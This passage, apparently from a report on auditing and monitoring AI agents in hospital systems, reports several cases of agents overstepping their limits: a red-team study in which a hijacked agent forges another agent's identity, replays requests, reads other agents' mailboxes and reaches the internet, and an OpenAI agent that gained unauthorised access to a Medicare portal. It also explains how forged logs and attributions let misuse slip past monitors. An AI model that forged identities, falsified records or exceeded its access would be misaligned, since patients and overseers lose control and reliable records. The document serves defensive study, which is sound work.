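Alzahrani and Alaskar derived four requirements from clinical governance, the framework that makes health organisations accountable for their care and research. *Containment* means each agent stays within its role. *Attribution* means every action can be traced to the agent that took it. *Non-interference* means no agent can read or alter another's work. *Protected oversight* means agents can't read the audit data or send anything out except by approved routes. They used these requirements to design twelve attacks by an agent called the worker, which they assumed an attacker fully controlled. They ran each attack 100 times against the original relay and 100 times against a repaired one.

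| Requirement | What the worker tried | Successes, original | Successes, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Connect directly to the reviewer agent | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | Connect directly to the gateway | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | Send a message on a forbidden route | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | Send a forbidden type of message | 0 | 0 |
| Containment | Send to an agent that doesn't exist | 0 | 0 |
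| Attribution | Send a message as the reviewer | 100 | 0 |
| Attribution | Replay an earlier valid request | 100 | 0 |
| Attribution | Send without a credential | Not applicable | 0 |
| Non-interference | Read the gateway's mailbox | 100 | 0 |
| Non-interference | Acknowledge the gateway's messages | 100 | 0 |
| Protected oversight | Read the whole ledger | 100 | 0 |
| Protected oversight | Connect to the internet | 100 | 0 |

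The original system blocked all 500 attempts to break containment but none of the 600 other attempts. One attack, in which the worker leaves out credentials, did not apply because the original system had none.

The ledger recorded much of this wrongly or not at all. It listed all 100 forged messages as ordinary messages from the reviewer, with no mention of the worker, because the relay had copied the sender's name from the message itself. It recorded nothing when the worker read the gateway's mailbox. The worker also acknowledged the gateway's messages, which marks them as handled so that the gateway never processes them. The ledger recorded 100 ordinary acknowledgements without identifying who had made them.

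An investigator using this ledger would have blamed the reviewer and searched its model, prompt and data for a fault while the worker carried on. Alzahrani and Alaskar consider a trusted but wrong log arguably worse than a missing one. Their verification suite missed the problem because it tested whether the system worked as designed, and the design accepted whatever name a message carried.

### The hardened relay

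The repair took about 80 lines of Python and did not change the agents or the routing policy. Each agent gets its own random token, and the relay rejects a message unless the token belongs to the named sender. Every request carries a nonce and a timestamp, so the relay can refuse replays and requests outside a 30-second window. Only a mailbox's owner can read it or acknowledge its messages, and only the operator's credential opens the ledger. The team also removed the containers' route to the internet.

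The hardened system blocked all 1,200 attempts. The relay still logged the 100 attempted impersonations, now as refusals, each with the worker's authenticated identity beside the name it claimed. The ledger also listed refused attempts to read or acknowledge another agent's messages under the worker's name.

Hardening added about 0.23 milliseconds to each handoff of a small message, and with 16 senders at once it reduced the number of messages the relay handled per second by 8%. Neither slowdown would matter much in Connexin, where a message typically waits about a quarter of a second for the recipient to check its mailbox.

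The study used one machine, two agents and invented messages, with scripts in place of a language model, so it shows what a hijacked agent could do but not how often a model would try. The new tokens are bearer tokens, so an attacker who could read the relay's traffic could copy them. Alzahrani and Alaskar would use mutual TLS or signed messages to guard against this. They also assumed that nobody had compromised the relay. Direct connections to another agent or to the internet bypass the relay, so another component has to log those attempts.

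Correctly attributing a request to an agent also doesn't show what prompted the agent to make it. If a line in a referral letter had prompted the worker's requests, the hardened ledger would identify the worker but contain no reference to the letter.

### What an entry should contain

The hardened ledger records the verified sender separately from the claimed one, and the other fields in an entry can separate verified from claimed information in the same way. In the discharge example, the enforcement point in front of the medication service is a good place to write the entry, because it receives the certificate, the token and the request together.

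HL7's *Resource AuditEvent* defines FHIR's standard format for such entries. The table shows the discharge entry in the draft format for FHIR's sixth release. A few of the format's names differ in the fifth release, which is still the published version.

| Field | Value in the example | Place in AuditEvent |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction | `discharge-4417` | `basedOn`, if the discharge has its own record |
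| Authenticated sender | `records-agent`, from its certificate | `agent.who` |
| Claimed sender | `records-agent`, from the message | None |
| Principal | `doctor-208`, from the token | A second `agent.who` |
| Delegation chain | Doctor, coordinating agent, records agent | One `agent` for each, without the links between them |
| Patient | p-5530 | `patient` |
| Purpose | Treatment | `authorization` |
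| Operation and arguments | Search for current medicines | `action`, `entity.query` |
| Policy version | Medication access rules, version 12 | `agent.policy` |
| Decision | Allowed, because the patient matches the token | None of its own |
| Outcome | List returned, with its version number | `outcome`, `entity.what` |
| Time | 14:05:03 | `occurred`, `recorded` |
| Writer of the entry | The medication service | `source.observer` |

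An audit log can easily omit a request's arguments, which are the specific values supplied with an action, such as the recipient. Zhao points out that the IETF's draft on agent identity lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not its arguments. A log that met this minimum could show that the coordinating agent sent a message to the insurer without showing that the patient's full medication list was attached.

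The policy version matters because rules change. *Faramesh* (2026) counts a decision record as complete only if someone could use it to reproduce the decision from the same inputs. If the hospital tightened its rules in March, a reviewer who tested a February request against the March rules could wrongly find a violation.

*Faramesh* also separates the record of what a system decided from the record of what happened, which matters when a request is refused. For example, a planted line might lead the records agent to ask for the medicines of a second patient, p-7718. The enforcement point would refuse, so no data would move. A log of only completed actions would omit the request, and the hospital would lose what may be the only trace of the planted line. The refusal therefore needs an entry with all the same fields, with p-7718 as the patient and "refused, patient not in token" as the decision.

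*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for clinical agents, adds a description of the information the agent had, consisting of pointers to FHIR records, a timestamp and a digest. An investigator can use these to find the referral letter that the agent read before it made the request.

### What FHIR can and cannot express

AuditEvent has a place for most of the entry, but it can't record who acted for whom. It would list the doctor, the coordinating agent and the records agent only as three participants. *FHIR 40293*, an item in HL7's issue tracker, raises this problem for two clinicians who work for different organisations, and suggests several fixes, including a new link between participants or an optional extension. Recording the claimed sender would also need an extension. The log can record a refusal as a failed outcome with a reason, or as a separate entry, since HL7 counts access control decisions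 among the events worth logging.

FHIR also has a Provenance format, which describes how a piece of data came to exist, whereas AuditEvent covers how somebody used it. HL7's *Resource Provenance* defines the missing field, `onBehalfOf`, which identifies whom an agent acted for. In a Provenance record for the draft summary, the hospital could state that the records agent wrote it on the doctor's behalf, name the medication list as a source and include a signature. Release 4 allowed `onBehalfOf` to refer to a Device, the category that covers software, but the Release 6 draft accepts people and organisations and not a Device. Under the Release 6 draft, the hospital can record that the records agent acted for the doctor but not that it acted for the coordinating agent, so the record omits the middle of the delegation chain.

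IHE, an organisation that publishes instructions for applying health data standards, fills some gaps. Its *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)* puts the identifier of the caller's OAuth token in `agent.policy`. If the hospital's token service keeps its own log, a reviewer can look the token up there and find the doctor. IHE also covers `X-Request-Id`, a request number in the message header that the client and the server can both log, so a reviewer could match their entries by that number instead of by time.

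HL7's instructions require the log entry for a search to contain the entire request, unaltered and with its headers, so that investigators can see exactly what a misbehaving client sent. Following this literally would copy the caller's access token into the log, where an attacker could find it. The software in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026) removes the authorisation header before writing its record, which seems the better rule.

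HL7 also advises against storing search results in the log, because this would duplicate sensitive data and a reviewer can run the search again. But if the data has changed, for example because the doctor has stopped a medicine since the discharge, the new search returns a different list from the one the agent saw. Storing the version number of each record returned avoids this problem without copying the record's contents.

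### Hash chains

All of these fields are useless if someone can edit them afterwards. A *hash chain* makes edits visible by including a digest of each entry in the next one. In the version that *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses, entry $i$ with contents $e_i$ gets the digest

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, i \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ joins the pieces end to end. Here are three entries with invented digests, shortened from the usual 64 characters to four.

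| $i$ | Contents | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `records-agent`, read medicines, p-5530, allowed | `0000` | `8c1f` |
| 2 | `records-agent`, read medicines, p-7718, refused | `8c1f` | `d27a` |
| 3 | `records-agent`, save draft summary, p-5530, allowed | `d27a` | `51be` |

Suppose an administrator wants to hide the request about the second patient and changes p-7718 to p-5530 in entry 2. The entry's contents no longer produce the digest `d27a`, so the chain fails verification there. If the administrator also replaces entry 2's digest, it no longer matches the previous digest stored in entry 3. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recalculate entry 3, making the chain consistent again with a different final digest. Only a copy of the original final digest, `51be`, kept somewhere else would expose the change.

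Cutting off the end of the log is even easier, because if the administrator deletes entries 2 and 3, the remaining chain is still valid. The hospital therefore has to regularly send the latest digest to a place that its log administrators can't alter, which engineers call *anchoring*. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots, notes that the interval between anchors determines how much recent history could disappear without immediate detection, and suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high.

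A chained log takes little time or storage. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measurement of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

### False entries in an intact chain

A hash chain shows whether anyone has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but not whether the entry was true. If Connexin's original relay had chained its ledger, the chain would have passed every check while preserving all 100 forged messages under the reviewer's name.

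The program that carries out a model's tool calls, often called a *harness*, usually also writes the record of the run. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. The researchers also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software.

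Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason or one other in 19 of 28 unmodified runs, and the resulting records look complete.

Careful reading does not reliably find such gaps. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals.

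A second record, written by something outside the harness, worked far better. The researchers' test environment kept its own ledger of what passed between the harness and the model and of what the harness did to its surroundings. They compared this ledger with the harness's record to find events the harness had omitted, which appeared only in the ledger, and events it had invented, which appeared only in its own record. On one set of runs, with all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. These were coding tasks in a controlled environment, where nothing could bypass the ledger. A hospital would have to make sure that no request could reach the record system by a route the ledger didn't cover.

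The hospital already has most of what it needs for such a comparison, because the medication service and the records agent both log each read. HL7 recommends that every system involved in an event write its own entry, and treats conflicting entries, or fewer entries than expected, as signs of a security problem. In Connexin, the reviewer's own log would have shown that the reviewer never sent the 100 messages. But the comparison is of little use if one team can edit both logs.

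Zhao applies this to a statement such as "a doctor approved every release to an insurer". If the approval log is complete, one release without an approval disproves the statement. To support it, the hospital needs a record of every release, kept by a system that the agent doesn't control, and a matching approval for each one. If the approval log for one afternoon has been lost, nobody can tell whether a doctor approved that afternoon's releases.

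### Signed receipts

When two organisations disagree, each can produce a log that supports its own account. A *receipt* is a signed statement that one party gives the other at the time. If the medication service receives request $m$, makes decision $d$ and returns result $y$ at time $t$, it could use its private key $k_s$ to calculate

$$\rho = \mathrm{Sign}_{k_s}\big(H(m), d, H(y), t\big)$$

and send this back with the list. The records agent keeps the receipt. If someone later accuses the agent of leaving a medicine out of the summary, the hospital can compare the list the agent used with $H(y)$. The service can't deny having sent that list, and the agent can't pretend that it received another.

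Receipts can also protect the innocent party. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an older system, PeerReview, in which every computer signs its messages, and witnesses check the logs. When the witnesses detect a fault, the signatures link it to the computer responsible, and a computer that followed the rules can always disprove a false accusation.

Prakash's tokens can hold a similar record. When an agent finishes a task, it can add a signed block containing a digest of the result, the cost and whether anyone verified the outcome. The token then holds the whole history, from the person who authorised the task to its outcome. But the block is optional, and the agent that did the work signs it. An agent that had misused its authority could leave the block out or sign a false one, so a receipt from the service that carried out the request is stronger evidence.

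### Reasons and confirmations

*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends that logs also include the user's original prompt and any reasoning the agent gave. An investigator may well want both. If the records agent wrote "the cardiologist's letter asks me to check the second patient", the investigator would know to examine the letter.

An agent's explanation for a request is not evidence that the agent was allowed to see the data, so an enforcement point ignores it. An agent might write "the doctor has approved this" because a document told it so, or because that sentence often precedes this kind of request. To find out whether the doctor approved, a reviewer has to check the token and the log of the service that issued it. For this reason, *Faramesh* calls for decisions that reviewers can check without the agent's reasoning.

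Readers tend to give such text too much weight. Dai and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 what had happened in the 14 runs where the harness had added an invented sentence, and each time the model quoted the sentence as the agent's own report. The three models they tested also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from anything other than the agent's own words.

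A logged click can mislead in the same way. In Zhao's example, the agent's chat window recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the authorisation server had no approval for it. The email broke the policy, which required an approval from that server naming the recipient and the attachment. The chat record shows only that something happened in a window under that user's account. Even a proper approval doesn't show what the person understood when giving it.

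### Tracing what came from an improper read

Suppose the check on patient numbers failed for an hour and the records agent did read the medicine records of patient p-7718. The log shows the read, but the hospital now needs to know where the information went. Tallam asks what should happen to results that agents have already derived from data they are no longer allowed to use.

The log can answer the first part if each entry lists its inputs. Picture a graph with an arrow from every item to whatever an agent made from it. The results to examine after an improper read $x$ are all those that the arrows lead to:

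$$D(x) = \{\, y : x \to \cdots \to y \,\}.$$

Here $D(x)$ might contain the draft summary, the discharge plan built on it, a message to the insurer and a note in the pharmacy agent's memory. Tallam describes PCAS, a system that keeps such a graph of messages, tool calls and results, and uses it to decide on requests while the agents are running. The same graph would also help investigators.

FHIR's Provenance covers the summary and the plan, if the hospital stores them as FHIR records. It does not cover an agent's memory, where provenance is easily lost. When a conversation grows too long, many agents replace it with a summary, a step known as *compaction*. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends an audit entry at each compaction that lists which identifiers and restrictions survived and includes a digest of the full text and a pointer to it. Without that entry, the pharmacy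 agent's notes could still list a medicine when no record remains of which patient it was for.

The graph, like the file tracking by Hossain and colleagues, will include items that used nothing from the second patient's list, so a person has to read each item and decide whether it was affected. The hospital can delete an unsigned draft, but a signed note needs a visible correction. A clinician should check any prescription that relied on the wrong list. The hospital can only ask the insurer to delete the message.

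### Who may read the log

A log this detailed reveals who was admitted, which specialists opened the chart and which categories of record an agent asked for. A refusal that names the protected category reveals that the patient has records in it, just as a notice of withheld data would. HL7 describes AuditEvent records as very sensitive and says access to them should be tightly controlled. A patient who asks who has seen her chart could receive the entries about her, with some details masked.

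Agents should not be able to read any of the log. In Connexin, the ledger gave the worker an overview of everything the other agents were doing. The staff who investigate incidents need access, but the staff who run the agents should not be able to change entries. The log system should also record each time someone opens the log.

Logging prompts adds the most risk. A prompt to the records agent may contain much of a patient's chart, so a log that stores every prompt becomes a second copy of the patient records, often with weaker access rules. In their review, *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that some authors want agents' conversations kept in readable language so that people can follow them, while others warn that the flow of patient data between agents is already a privacy risk.

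A compromise is to store the text once, encrypted and under strict access rules, and to put only a pointer and a digest in the log. Most reviews would then not require opening the text. A plain digest can still reveal a short entry, because anyone who suspects that the entry reads "lithium 400 mg" can calculate the digest of those words and compare it with the one in the log. Using HMAC with a secret key prevents this.

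The method also lets the hospital delete old prompts. *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted text after a set period but keeps the row. The chain still verifies because it was calculated from the digest. But an investigator can then confirm only that the enforcement point allowed a request at 14:05, and can no longer read the letter that led the agent to make it.

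## Why alerts may miss unauthorised requests

Staff usually open an audit log because somebody suspects a problem. To find problems that nobody has reported, a hospital runs a monitoring program that reads new log entries and alerts staff to some of them.

The simplest programs use fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an employee opens a colleague's chart. Others set a threshold, perhaps 200 charts in an hour. A third method compares current activity with past activity. *From Simulation to Healthcare* describes software that learns from a record system's logs how much data legitimate users normally request and which types of record they open. The software raises an alert when someone requests far more than usual in a short time or tries to open records outside their normal range.

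### A valid request for the wrong person

Suppose the doctor has just started discharging patient p-5530 when a receptionist asks the coordinating agent why the patient is in hospital. The receptionist is allowed to see when patients leave but not their diagnoses. The coordinating agent should pass the question on under the receptionist's authority, but it mistakenly attaches the doctor's token, which is still valid. The enforcement point allows the request, and the receptionist gets the diagnosis, because the records agent proves its identity, the token covers this patient and the doctor is allowed to read the chart.

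An alert based on refusals isn't triggered, because the enforcement point allowed the request. The records agent opens thousands of charts a week, so one more doesn't bring it near an alert threshold. The request also matches the agent's past behaviour, since it reads charts for doctors all day. The only sign of the error is that the person logged in to the chat window differs from the person named in the token. Those two identities are recorded in different systems' logs, so a rule that reads only one log can't compare them.

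Tuning the rule would not help. An alert rule is a function $a$ that takes a log entry $x$ and returns 1 for an alert or 0 for none. If the doctor's own request would have produced entry $x_1$, the receptionist's request produced $x_2$, and the two entries differ only in ways that are irrelevant to the rule, then

$$a(x_1) = a(x_2).$$

The log lacks the evidence that would distinguish the two requests, so the alert rule has to flag both or neither. To flag only one, the hospital has to record more information.

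Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, prove that if log entries don't record which delegation each action belonged to, the same log can fit several assignments of actions to delegations. In one of their examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. An investigator could count one task by grouping the entries by time, two by grouping them by tool, or five by using the trace numbers that the software attached. The agent had permission for all five actions, and the systems logged each one correctly.

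Unauthorised requests are harder to detect when a system has several agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) notes that each agent's tool calls can look normal even when the relation between the calls looks abnormal. Logs from different agents also arrive at different times, so a program that compares them may run before it has all the entries.

### Twenty improper requests in a million

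Even when the log contains the evidence, improper requests are so rare that most alerts are likely to be false. Imagine a hospital whose systems handle 1,000,000 requests a day, 20 of them improper. Its monitor detects 99% of improper requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of proper ones. If $p$ is the share of requests that are improper, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

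$$\frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}.$$

The monitor produces about 1,000 false alerts and 20 true ones a day, so about 2% of its alerts are true. The table shows what happens if engineers reduce the false-alarm rate without lowering the detection rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 20 | 17% |
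| 0.001% | 10 | 20 | 66% |

If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the first monitor creates 170 hours of work a day, which would occupy about 21 people. A tenfold lower false-alarm rate cuts this to 20 hours, so two or three people could check every alert, although five out of six would still be false.

The calculation assumes that the monitor detects every kind of improper request equally well. If five of the 20 improper requests resemble the receptionist's, their log entries look like those of proper requests, and the monitor flags them no more often than proper ones. Reducing false alarms would not help the monitor detect those five.

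Accuracy, the share of all requests that a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor guide when misuse is this rare. *Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports an accuracy of about 99% on labelled data from a UK hospital. In the example above, a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate.

### What monitoring of hospital staff has found

Real hospitals can have far more alerts than this. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *Get Your Workload in Order* that Vanderbilt University Medical Center recorded about 1.8 million accesses to patient records on a typical workday and generated more than 30,000 alerts. That is about 1.7% of accesses. Checking the alerts at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. They add that such systems usually find few actual violations.

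The researchers studied four of the rules more closely, using 28 workdays of logs from 2017. The rules flagged employees who shared a surname, department or address with the patient, or who lived within half a mile of the patient. Even after they removed repeat visits to the same chart on the same day, the rules produced about 420 alerts a day.

Yan and colleagues then calculated which alerts a privacy office should check when it can't check them all. In their model, the office varies its priorities at random, and employees tempted to snoop weigh the chance of getting caught. The model predicts that the office can deter them all with enough staff to check less than a quarter of the alerts. This result depends on the rewards and penalties the researchers chose.

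Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, looked for accesses without a reason rather than ones that matched a suspicious pattern. Using one week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users, they searched the hospital's other data for a link between each user and patient. If a patient had an appointment with the doctor who opened her chart, the appointment explained the access.

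Their method explained more than 94% of accesses, but many of these were repeats, explained by the same user having opened the chart before. Appointments, visits and documents involving the same doctor explained only about 11% of first accesses. Much of the gap came from nurses and specialists, whose names are often missing from the appointment. The researchers narrowed the gap by adding orders for tests and medicines, and by inferring from the logs which staff worked together. On the last day, the combined explanations covered 73% of first accesses.

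Explaining 94% of accesses would still leave up to 38,000 a day unexplained. It is also hard to judge how often the method gives false explanations, because Fabbri and LeFevre tested for them with random pairs of users and patients. Such pairs are easier to reject than an access by a nurse who looks up a patient on her own ward out of curiosity.

The clearest evidence on responding to alerts comes from *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022). Over seven months in 2018, a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees who had opened charts without permission. It emailed 219 of them a warning the same night and sent the other 225 nothing. Four of the warned employees (2%) did it again, compared with 90 of the others (40%).

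The article says the hospital chose the recipients at random, though its title calls the trial non-randomised. Culbertson works for Protenus, which sells monitoring of this kind. The trial included only people the monitoring system caught, so it provides no estimate of how many the system missed.

There is less research on automated detectors. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* found only 18 relevant studies among 130 articles, then compared several methods on simulated logs. The most precise method for detecting anomalies had a precision of 65.5%, so about a third of its alerts were false. A different method had the best recall, 97.7%. *Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* notes that tests on real audit logs are rare, and that few researchers have examined separate baselines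 for each role or how to keep a model up to date.

### Agents without a stable routine

The base-rate arithmetic is the same for agents. Fabbri and LeFevre's method should also work for them, because a discharge order can explain an agent's access to a chart just as it can explain a doctor's. But repeat accesses need more care with agents. If a records agent opens the wrong chart once, that access should not count as an explanation for opening the same chart again.

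Vanderbilt's rules work for agents' requests only if the log identifies the person behind each request. An agent has no surname or neighbours, so the rules must be applied to the employee who asked it to open the chart. They can't be if the log records only a service account.

Deterrence is less likely to work on agents. A warning can deter an employee because she has reason to fear for her job. An agent that follows a planted instruction doesn't weigh the risk of punishment, and the person who planted it may be beyond the hospital's reach. For an agent, the equivalent of Jiang and colleagues' warning email is to stop its access the same day and correct whatever caused the request.

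Agents cause the most trouble for alerts that compare requests with past behaviour. An agent's work can change with every prompt, while a ward nurse's changes slowly. Mishra and Sharad point out that agents may use different tools in a different order for the same request, retry failed steps and start unplanned sub-agents. A new model or type of task could also change the pattern suddenly. A monitor that adapts slowly will give staff many false alerts after each update, but one that adapts quickly can learn to treat an agent's mistakes as normal.

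Alerts may have no baseline of normal behaviour to compare requests against. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), detecting gradual change requires records of behaviour across many sessions, which current software for deploying agents doesn't keep.

The task is a more stable baseline. Mishra and Sharad propose recording which types of tool, action and data a delegation has involved so far. If that range widens and nobody has granted more authority, the system flags the delegation. In their example, a user asks for a summary of quarterly sales. The agent reads the sales file and searches customer records, which is plausible for the task, but then opens a table of employees' pay and posts details in a widely shared channel. The flag doesn't show whether an attacker, a misunderstanding or reasonable initiative caused the change, so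 a person has to review it.

### Whether other agents raise the alarm

The pharmacy agent might notice that a request makes no sense for a discharge, but it is less certain that the agent would act on this. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often check less when they work in a team.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible with the patients in the test. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coders that used the same model. The researchers typically ran each combination of model and setup about 30 times.

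The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

In the transcripts for Mythos Preview, teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, found harm to patients less often and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and attempted a fix, the difference shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. They call the cause *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research on bystanders in emergencies.

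The pattern was weaker in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, and Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap. All the models came from Anthropic.

Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work did not consistently close the gap, even when they were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but not others. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. Together, these changes raised the sepsis score by 32 points over an ordinary team. The safety lead alone added 26 points, and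 the document alone added 15.

Srinivasan and colleagues did not test attacks or access control, so applying their results to unauthorised requests is an inference. Still, the pharmacy agent is in much the same position as one of the coders, because it has a narrow task and an odd request may look like another agent's responsibility. A hospital should therefore not rely on agents to report one another unless it has given one of them that job.

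A safety lead in a hospital should have less power than the one in the experiment, because permission to change anything would make it the most dangerous agent to subvert. It needs to read the delegation records and pause tasks, but not edit charts. Text that it reads could also mislead it, so its approval should never cancel an alert from a fixed rule.

### Comparing records from different systems

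Alerts work better when they compare two records that should agree. The table shows four such signals.

| Signal | Records to compare | Possible innocent cause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claimed sender differs from the authenticated one | The message and the sender's credential | A badly configured agent | Whether a correctly named agent had a reason to ask |
| No order or appointment matches the access | The access log and the clinical records | An emergency patient whom reception has not admitted | Whether the access served the appointment |
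| The delegation chain is longer than the task allows | The delegation record and a limit for that task | A case that needed an extra specialist | Whether the chain began with the right principal |
| An agent opened a planted test record | The access log and a list of test records | A report covering every patient | Whether requests for real patients were proper |

Alerting on a sender mismatch should cause few false alarms, because a correctly configured agent has no reason to use another agent's name. In Alzahrani and Alaskar's hardened ledger, a rule comparing the two names would have flagged every impersonation attempt without any history of the agents' behaviour.

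A limit on chain length works best for routine tasks. If a discharge normally involves a coordinating agent and one specialist agent at a time, a request that has passed through four agents is worth reviewing.

A test record can describe a fictitious patient who has no appointments, so no clinician or agent has a reason to open it. Alzahrani and Alaskar similarly placed 100 test messages in the gateway's mailbox before their attacks. A live hospital must keep the fictitious patient out of bed counts, drug orders and research data.

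None of these four signals would flag the receptionist's request, because the sender was genuine, the patient had a discharge order, the chain was short and the record was real. To catch it, the hospital needs to compare the person who logged in with the principal in the token. Mishra and Sharad's proposed gateway would make this possible by giving each delegation an identifier tied to the authenticated user. When one agent delegates to another, the new identifier links to the previous one, so an investigator can retrieve everything done under the original request.

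If a tool call arrives without this information, the gateway marks it as unbound instead of leaving the field empty, so the hospital can raise an alert about the missing evidence. The gateway records only calls that pass through it. Mishra and Sharad work for Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs.

### From an alert to a stopped agent

An alert should reach someone on duty who has the authority to pause an agent. A privacy officer who reads a weekly report can still discipline an employee, but an agent could open thousands of charts before the officer reads it. The alert should also go to the doctor named in the token, because she knows whether she asked for the chart. The monitoring system should contact her directly, so that a subverted agent can't answer on her behalf.

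When the agent belongs to another organisation, that organisation may also have to alert the one whose system was accessed. Robinson (2026), in *OpenAI’s Medicare Incident Raises Health Security Questions*, reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026 while looking for health spending figures for an internal evaluation. OpenAI identified the activity in August while reviewing its models' behaviour and first notified Services Australia, the responsible agency, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and the investigation was still under way when Robinson wrote.

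The damage depends on the whole delay. If an agent makes $v$ improper requests per second, and detection, human review and withdrawal of its credential take $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t_3$ seconds, then it can make about

$$v(t_1 + t_2 + t_3)$$

requests before it stops. An agent that opens one wrong chart every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in eight hours but only 30 in five minutes. A credential that expires quickly is little help if the alert waits in a queue overnight.

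A hospital could shorten the delay by stopping agents automatically, but if only 2% of alerts are real, this would interrupt about 50 proper tasks, some of them urgent, for every improper one. It makes more sense to pause a task automatically for signals with few innocent causes, such as a false sender name, and have a person review the rest. The pause should cover only the suspect delegation, so that the records agent can keep working for other patients. Staff also need to know which task has stopped so that somebody can finish it by hand.

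Stopping the coordinating agent may not stop the agents it has already set to work. Reid and colleagues call the agents left running "orphaned instances", and stress that withdrawing permission mid-task must interrupt running agents. The response therefore has to use the delegation record to reach every agent that received part of the task.

Hospitals can test their alerts by rehearsing an unauthorised request. After their experience with Connexin, Alzahrani and Alaskar suggest that committees ask, before approving a system, whether anyone has tested it with a compromised agent. In a copy of the hospital's system with fictitious patients, testers could script an agent to make a request for the wrong principal with a valid credential. They would record whether an alert appeared, who received it, and how long the agent and all its delegates took to stop.

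A few successful tests are weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. If it catches the unauthorised request in all of $n$ independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is roughly $3/n$. A monitor that passes 30 tests could therefore still miss one request in ten, and supporting the 99% detection rate assumed earlier would take about 300 tests without a miss. These limits apply only to the kinds of request that the testers scripted. The hospital should repeat the tests whenever it changes a model, a prompt or an agent's permissions.

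## Legal duties, official guidance and current practice

US health privacy law requires hospitals to evaluate their security periodically but does not mention AI agents or simulated attacks by them. Most binding rules that affect agents refer to software, users or AI systems in general. More specific guidance appeared in 2026, but it is voluntary.

### HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs patient data in the United States. It binds hospitals, health insurers and their *business associates*, which are companies that handle patient data on their behalf. Its Security Rule lists technical safeguards in title 45, section 164.312 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

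The access control standard allows access to electronic patient data only for "persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. An agent is a software program, so the rule applies to it. Hospitals must also give each user a unique name or number and have a procedure for emergency access. The audit control standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding patient data. The authentication standard requires hospitals to verify that a person or entity seeking access "is the one claimed".

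HIPAA requires a log, but it does not list the fields or require protection against later edits. It also does not clearly require the log to distinguish an agent from a person. The Security Rule defines a user as a person or entity with authorised access, and a hospital could argue that a records agent using a doctor's login is just the doctor's tool. The better reading is that the doctor's unique user number must track her own activity, which it can't do if an agent shares it.

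The authentication standard comes closest to requiring that a log be accurate. Connexin's original relay kept a ledger but accepted whatever sender name a message carried. A hospital that used such a relay for patient data might claim to meet the audit standard, but it would have trouble showing that it verified who made each request.

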